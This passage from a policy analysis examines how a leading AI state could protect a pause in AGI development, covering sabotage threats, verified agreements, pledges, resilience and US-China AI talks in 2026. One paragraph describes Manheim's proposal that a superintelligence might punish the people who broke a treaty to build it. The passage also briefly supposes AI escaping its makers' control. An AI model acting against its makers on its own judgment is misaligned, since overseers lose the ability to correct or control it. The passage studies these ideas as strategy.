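Stokes does discuss bombing datacenters as one option, including before China has developed AGI. He calls it the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, as the French site Developpez.com reported in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event in early September, he said agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need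 to justify such measures.

If the American government still needed an exercise to learn when it would intervene, it could not yet make a precise threat. Rehearsing the decision would let the government make it faster, and a rival that heard of the rehearsal might take the threat more seriously. The exercise would be more useful before a pause than during one.

Other parts of the report weaken the case for force. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He warns that there might be no clear or observable moment when AGI arrives. He also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley. If he is right, a president would have less reason to fear a Chinese breakthrough and would find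 it harder to know that one had happened.

Chinese commentators focused on the strikes. The news site 观察者网, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), said the proposal used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure and pushed technological competition towards a shooting war. A version of the article on 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, acknowledged that a think tank does not decide American policy, but said that discussing such attacks openly would poison the atmosphere. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who called it the height of recklessness to strike datacenters for what they might do in future.

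Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, objected to comparing AGI to nuclear weapons. He told 看看新闻, in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), that AGI would underlie almost all future technology, much like the internet, and that nobody would call the internet a weapon. He took the report as a sign that the United States was growing impatient in its competition with China.

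These are the views of news outlets and one researcher, and the Chinese government may see the matter differently. Peng and the article objected that the United States would have no right to attack, and neither suggested that it would not dare to. If Chinese leaders agree, they could believe an American threat and still not stop. They might hide or disperse their datacenters, or promise retaliation. An American pause would answer part of Peng's objection, because the United States would accept the same limit on a general-purpose technology. It would do less to reassure those in China who already regard calls for a slowdown as containment.

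## Comparing sabotage threats with other ways to protect a pause

China might continue its AI projects even if it believed an American threat to sabotage them, so a state that leads in AI and wants to pause has reason to consider other protections. It could negotiate a verifiable agreement, with sabotage as the penalty for a breach. It could exchange promises with its rival about how each will use its AI. Or it could prepare to withstand a rival that pulls ahead.

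| Option | Needed before the pause | Protection for the leader | Likeliest failure | How the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage threats alone | Good intelligence, access to the rival's projects and a red line both sides know | Discourages or delays a breakout | The rival hides, or doubts that the leader will act | The leader resumes on its own judgment, perhaps under threat itself |
| Verified agreement with sabotage as the penalty | A treaty, inspectors and a count of chips | Both sides stop, so the lead survives | A secret project, or a state that withdraws | Both resume on agreed terms |
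| Pledges of restraint | Promises that would still bind a much stronger state | Makes being overtaken less dangerous | The stronger state breaks its word | The leader resumes when it chooses |
| Resilience | Strong defences, spare capacity and the means to retaliate | Limits what a more advanced rival can do | The rival's AI outgrows the defences | The leader resumes before the gap becomes dangerous |

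Pledges and resilience do little to keep the rival from overtaking the leader. They are more useful to a leader that fears domination than to one that fears an accident, because a rival's promise not to attack anyone doesn't help if the rival loses control of its AI.

### Sabotage alone, or as the penalty in an agreement

A leader can threaten sabotage without anyone's consent, so this arrangement is the quickest to set up if the leader's agencies already have access to the rival's networks. But it has the least orderly ending, because the rival does not know when the leader will resume or how fast it will then go. The rival may also decide that the red line applies to the leader too, and threaten to sabotage the restart. In the earlier example, a leader with a six-month lead that needed two months to restart had four months to decide after a breach. If the rival could delay the restart by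 an expected 1.9 months, the same delay that the leader's own threat produced in the model, the leader would have only about two months to decide.

Mazarr also points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack. A threatened rival would therefore have a reason to hurry.

If the two states first agree on a limit and let inspectors check it, the leader will detect more breaches. Its government will also find it easier to act on them, because the rival accepted the limit. Suppose the chance of detection rises to 90% and the chance that the government decides to act rises to 80%, while sabotage still works 60% of the time. The chance of stopping a breakout then doubles, from 21% to 43%. If joining the pause is worth half as much to the rival as a successful breakout, the added loss from being stopped has to be about a sixth of the gain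 from success to deter it. Under threats alone, that loss had to be 1.4 times the gain.

Inspectors would also make mistaken attacks rarer. If one rival in ten breaks the pause, and inspectors report 90% of breaches and wrongly report 3% of compliant rivals, 77% of their reports would be correct. In the earlier example without inspectors, intelligence agencies flagged 80% of breaches and 15% of compliant rivals, and 37% of their reports were correct.

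MIRI favours early limits on chip factories and large datacenters, which fit such an agreement well. A half-built datacenter serves no customers and holds no model that the rival could copy elsewhere, so the penalty would do less harm and achieve more. But these limits would make the pause harder to end. If both states stop building chip factories, neither can return to its old rate of growth within a few months. The leader therefore could not resume quickly to protect itself, and would have to trust that the rival's breakout would be just as slow.

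The states could specify in the agreement how the pause ends. Both could resume development on a fixed date, or once their inspectors accept the same safety tests. A state that was six months ahead when the pause began would then still be six months ahead when it ended, and the trailing state may be hard to persuade. MIRI doubts that either the United States or China will accept inferiority, and writes that China clearly intends to match or exceed the United States through science and technology. It suggests combining threats with inducements, such as believable promises to share the benefits of AI.

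Agreements fail when a state cheats or leaves. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly violated it with an enormous weapons programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. That treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. If a pause agreement had the same rule, a leading AI state that needed two months to restart development would have one month to decide whether to restart in time for the other state's exit.

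A more ambitious design would create an international body that held most frontier computing in a few secure sites and ran AI development there. The body could halt a project by cutting off its access to chips and models. Each member state could also halt a project itself, by means ranging from shared off-switches to an attack as a last resort. These separate powers would be a safeguard against the body becoming tyrannical.

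Spreading the power to halt projects makes mistaken halts more likely. If ten members could each stop a project alone, and each had a 5% chance a year of doing so in error, the chance of at least one mistaken halt in a given year would be about 40%. That would be a serious problem for ordinary development but a minor one during a pause, when nobody is running frontier training. The members could vote to end the pause and resume training in joint facilities. The arrangement's weak point is that a host government could seize the site where the chips are kept. Founding such a body would probably take years, so a state with a six-month lead could not pause first and wait for the body to protect it.

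### Promises about how a state will use its AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning use superior AI to threaten their survival. The aim is to keep frightened states from attacking first. A leader that paused could use the same promise to make its rival more willing to join the pause, because the rival would have less to fear from what the leader did after resuming. The leader would want the same promise in return, in case the rival overtook it.

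Such promises are hard to believe because a state with a decisive advantage would no longer depend much on the countries that now hold it to its word. Its intentions may also change, since governments change and power may tempt even the people who made the promise.

States often show that a promise is sincere by giving something up for it. Patell and Guest argue that spending money alone would not work here, because a state that secretly planned to dominate others would gain more from reassuring them and so would pay more to do it. A pause may be better evidence of sincerity, because such a state would have to give up part of the advantage it wants.

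Suppose peace is worth 20 to any leader, and dominance is worth another 80 to an aggressive one. Racing has a 50% chance of provoking a war that leaves the leader with nothing, and otherwise lets them dominate. Racing is then worth 50 to an aggressive leader and 10 to a restrained one. If a payment could remove the risk of war, the aggressive leader would pay up to 50 and the restrained one only 10, so seeing a leader pay would not reassure the rival. Now suppose that a pause removes the risk of war but cuts the chance of dominance to 25%. Pausing is worth 40 to the aggressive leader, who races because racing is worth 50, and 20 to the restrained leader, who pauses because racing is worth only 10.

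In this example, a rival can tell from the pause what kind of leader it faces, but only while the risk of war is moderate. If racing carried a risk of war above 60%, the aggressive leader would pause too. A rival therefore learns less about the pausing state's intentions when the threat behind the pause is stronger.

Patell and Guest see more promise in payments that a state recovers by keeping its word. A state might place assets in escrow, with a third party that returns them unless the state breaks its promise. Both sides could do this for a pause. If outsiders detect 70% of breaches and the holder then keeps the deposit, a deposit of E deters a breakout when

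E > (G − B)/0.7,

where G is again the rival's gain from breaking out and B the value of joining the pause. If B is half of G, the deposit must be about 0.7 times the gain, or half the loss that a sabotage threat would have to impose. Nobody has to order an attack. But if the gain is close to world dominance, no state could deposit enough, and the money might seem trivial to a state that its AI was making far richer.

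A state might instead try to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to design superweapons no matter who asks. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee and list many difficulties. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would have to confirm both that the known systems refuse and that no secret ones exist. The refusal would have to cover ordinary research that might lead to weapons, and it would have to persist in every later system the AI helped to build. A pause only postpones that last problem, because nobody is building successors during it. A permanent refusal may also turn out to be a mistake, and nobody could then correct it, which should worry a leader that paused for safety reasons.

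A less convincing promise can be enough if the rival is uncertain about the danger it faces. To expect trampling, the rival must believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will obtain one, and that the leader would abuse it. If it puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 50%, the combined chance of trampling is 15%. Suppose it would consider attacking only if that chance were above 10%. A pledge that lowered the chance of abuse to 33% would bring the total below this threshold, and so would a pause that halved the leader's chance of obtaining the advantage.

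Manheim would leave enforcement to the AI. He proposes a broad public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking a treaty on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence that shared human values would probably know of the agreement from its training data, and might withhold rewards from the people who broke the treaty to build it, or even punish them. If it didn't care about treachery, they would have been foolish to build it. The plan needs no inspectors or weapons, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives at least marginally.

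A government that wanted dominance would aim for an AI that obeyed its makers and ignored the treaty. Manheim thinks such a system would be untrustworthy and building it self-defeating, but that government might trust the system because it obeyed. If a rival saw a 5% chance that its AI would inflict an equally large loss instead of delivering the gain it hoped for, the expected value of a breakout would fall by only a tenth. The punishment would also come after the rival had built superintelligence, too late to preserve the leader's lead. A leader that paused because AI might act against its makers may also not want to rely on AI doing so to protect the pause.

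### Living with a rival that pulls ahead

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and above all make its society harder to damage. Measures to do this include protecting infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice working with damaged systems.

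The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no state suddenly becomes able to dominate. Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers instead, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on infrastructure, or AI systems that cause harm on their own. Bombing another country's datacenters would remedy few of these. He also thinks neither government currently behaves as if defeat were near. He writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

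If that is right, China has less reason to attempt a breakout, but also less reason to accept a pause. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is compatible with a gradual path, though a faster one than many people expected.

Mazarr did not design the strategy for a pause, and continued investment conflicts with one. But he wants to avoid falling decisively behind, which is a looser aim than staying ahead. If a leader's defences let it tolerate being k months behind, its deadline for deciding to resume becomes

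(L + k)/s − R.

A leader with a six-month lead, a two-month restart and a tolerance of three months can wait seven months before restarting if the rival keeps to its old pace, compared with four if it had no tolerance. If the rival works twice as fast, the leader can wait two and a half months instead of one. If the rival works ten times as fast, the leader cannot restart in time even with the tolerance.

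In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy that draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They say the strategy is meant neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

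A paused leader could do some of this with existing AI, such as by using it to find and fix flaws in the software that runs power grids. But the rival's weapons would improve with its models, and countering them might eventually require AI that the pause prevented the leader from building. The leader would therefore have to track both how many months of lead remained and how well its defences were working, and resume development before its defences failed.

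### Exposed or protected datacenters

Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to leave their AI projects vulnerable, while Mazarr wants the United States to protect its projects so that nobody expects to gain by striking first. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on each side remaining able to wreck the other's projects.

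A paused state risks less than a racing one by leaving its large training clusters exposed to sabotage, because it has no frontier training run to lose. If the clusters are exposed, the rival can see that it could punish a secret restart. Protecting them would make a legitimate restart safer, but it would also make a secret one safer, and the rival can't easily tell which the paused state intends.

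Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the pause is cover for a sprint. If 80% of leaders planning a sprint would bury or disperse their training clusters, and 30% of honest leaders would do the same, then seeing that work begin should double the rival's estimate to 40%. If the leader instead leaves its clusters in the open, the estimate should fall to about 7%.

Other kinds of protection should alarm the rival less. Backup systems for hospitals and banks do not help a training run survive an attack, and neither does securing a model's weights, which mainly prevents theft that would erase the lead. A paused leader could protect its hospitals, banks and model weights while leaving its biggest clusters exposed. This would satisfy much of Mazarr's strategy and preserve the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on.

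Some protective measures can make the rival suspicious. Chips that serve customers can also train models, so a leader that scatters them to protect public services makes them harder to count. It could reduce the suspicion by placing them at sites with links too slow for large training runs and letting the rival check the links. Better security also keeps out spies who might otherwise confirm to the rival that the leader has stopped. Under an agreement, inspectors could confirm this instead. If the leader relies on threats alone, the rival may see tight security at the leader's laboratories as the start of a sprint.

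### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At the end of 2026 the United States and China had none of these arrangements, but they had begun to talk. Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September, and both governments published accounts of what he and Trump had agreed. The White House fact sheet, released on 25 September, announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

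*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments, which describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same account. The quoted passages contain no limit on AI development, no inspections and no promise to refrain from sabotage. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those communications could matter more than the AI channel if an act of sabotage set off a crisis.

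Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). During a pause, a leader could use such a channel to ask about a suspicious datacenter or to deny having caused a fire at one. Nothing published shows that the two governments intend it for either purpose.

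Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, and that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared testing methods would help a pause, because the states would need common tests to decide when to end it. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

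Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as further apart. A verified pause would need the kind of international control that Trump was rejecting.

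The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Even if both governments keep to it, a president could order an attack on a datacenter, because a person would have made the decision.

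The competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.

### Whether threats lead to cooperation or secrecy

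Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of sabotage to push states towards inspections and then towards a settled system of verification. Mazarr's essay presents the opposing view, that strategies based on threats may encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability." The wording comes from ChatGPT's summary of his strategy, which Mazarr quotes with approval.

The talks of 2026 are weak evidence for either side. They began even though neither government had publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, so states can evidently start talking without MAIM. But the talks had produced nothing close to the inspections a pause would need.

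*Against racing to AGI* uses a payoff table to set out the case for racing, which the paper rejects. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is better whatever the other state does. Suppose a threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. Holding back is now the best reply to a state that holds back, but racing is still the best reply to one that races. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. The threat makes cooperation possible, but each state still needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

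A rival's decision to open its datacenters to inspectors depends on a similar kind of trust. In the earlier figures, if a rival keeps to the limit but admits no inspectors, the leader's agencies wrongly flag it 15% of the time. If the leader attacks after half of its alarms and 60% of attacks work, the rival has a 4.5% chance of being successfully attacked. Inspections would clear up the false alarms, but they would also show the leader exactly where to strike. If an attack on an inspected site works 90% of the time, opening up is safer only if the rival thinks the leader is less than 5% likely to attack anyway.

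If the leader were certain to act on every alarm, the rival could accept up to a 10% chance that the leader would attack a site it had inspected. A stronger threat can therefore give the rival more reason to accept inspection, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but only if it does not also make the rival more afraid of such an attack. Inspection would expose a rival that is breaking out, so a stronger threat gives that rival more reason to hide.

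Nuclear history gives some support to both views. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger, secret programme, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran accepted stricter inspections in 2015 after years of sanctions, sabotage and threats, but it received sanctions relief in return. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz, which inspectors had visited for years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors the following month. A Chinese government deciding whether to open its datacenters to inspectors would probably take these events into account.

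Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack AI projects would ease this fear, but it would also remove the threat of sabotage. A leader that wanted to keep the threat could instead promise not to attack any project that inspectors had cleared. The rival would have more reason to believe this promise if the leader's own datacenters were open to the same inspectors and subject to the same penalty.
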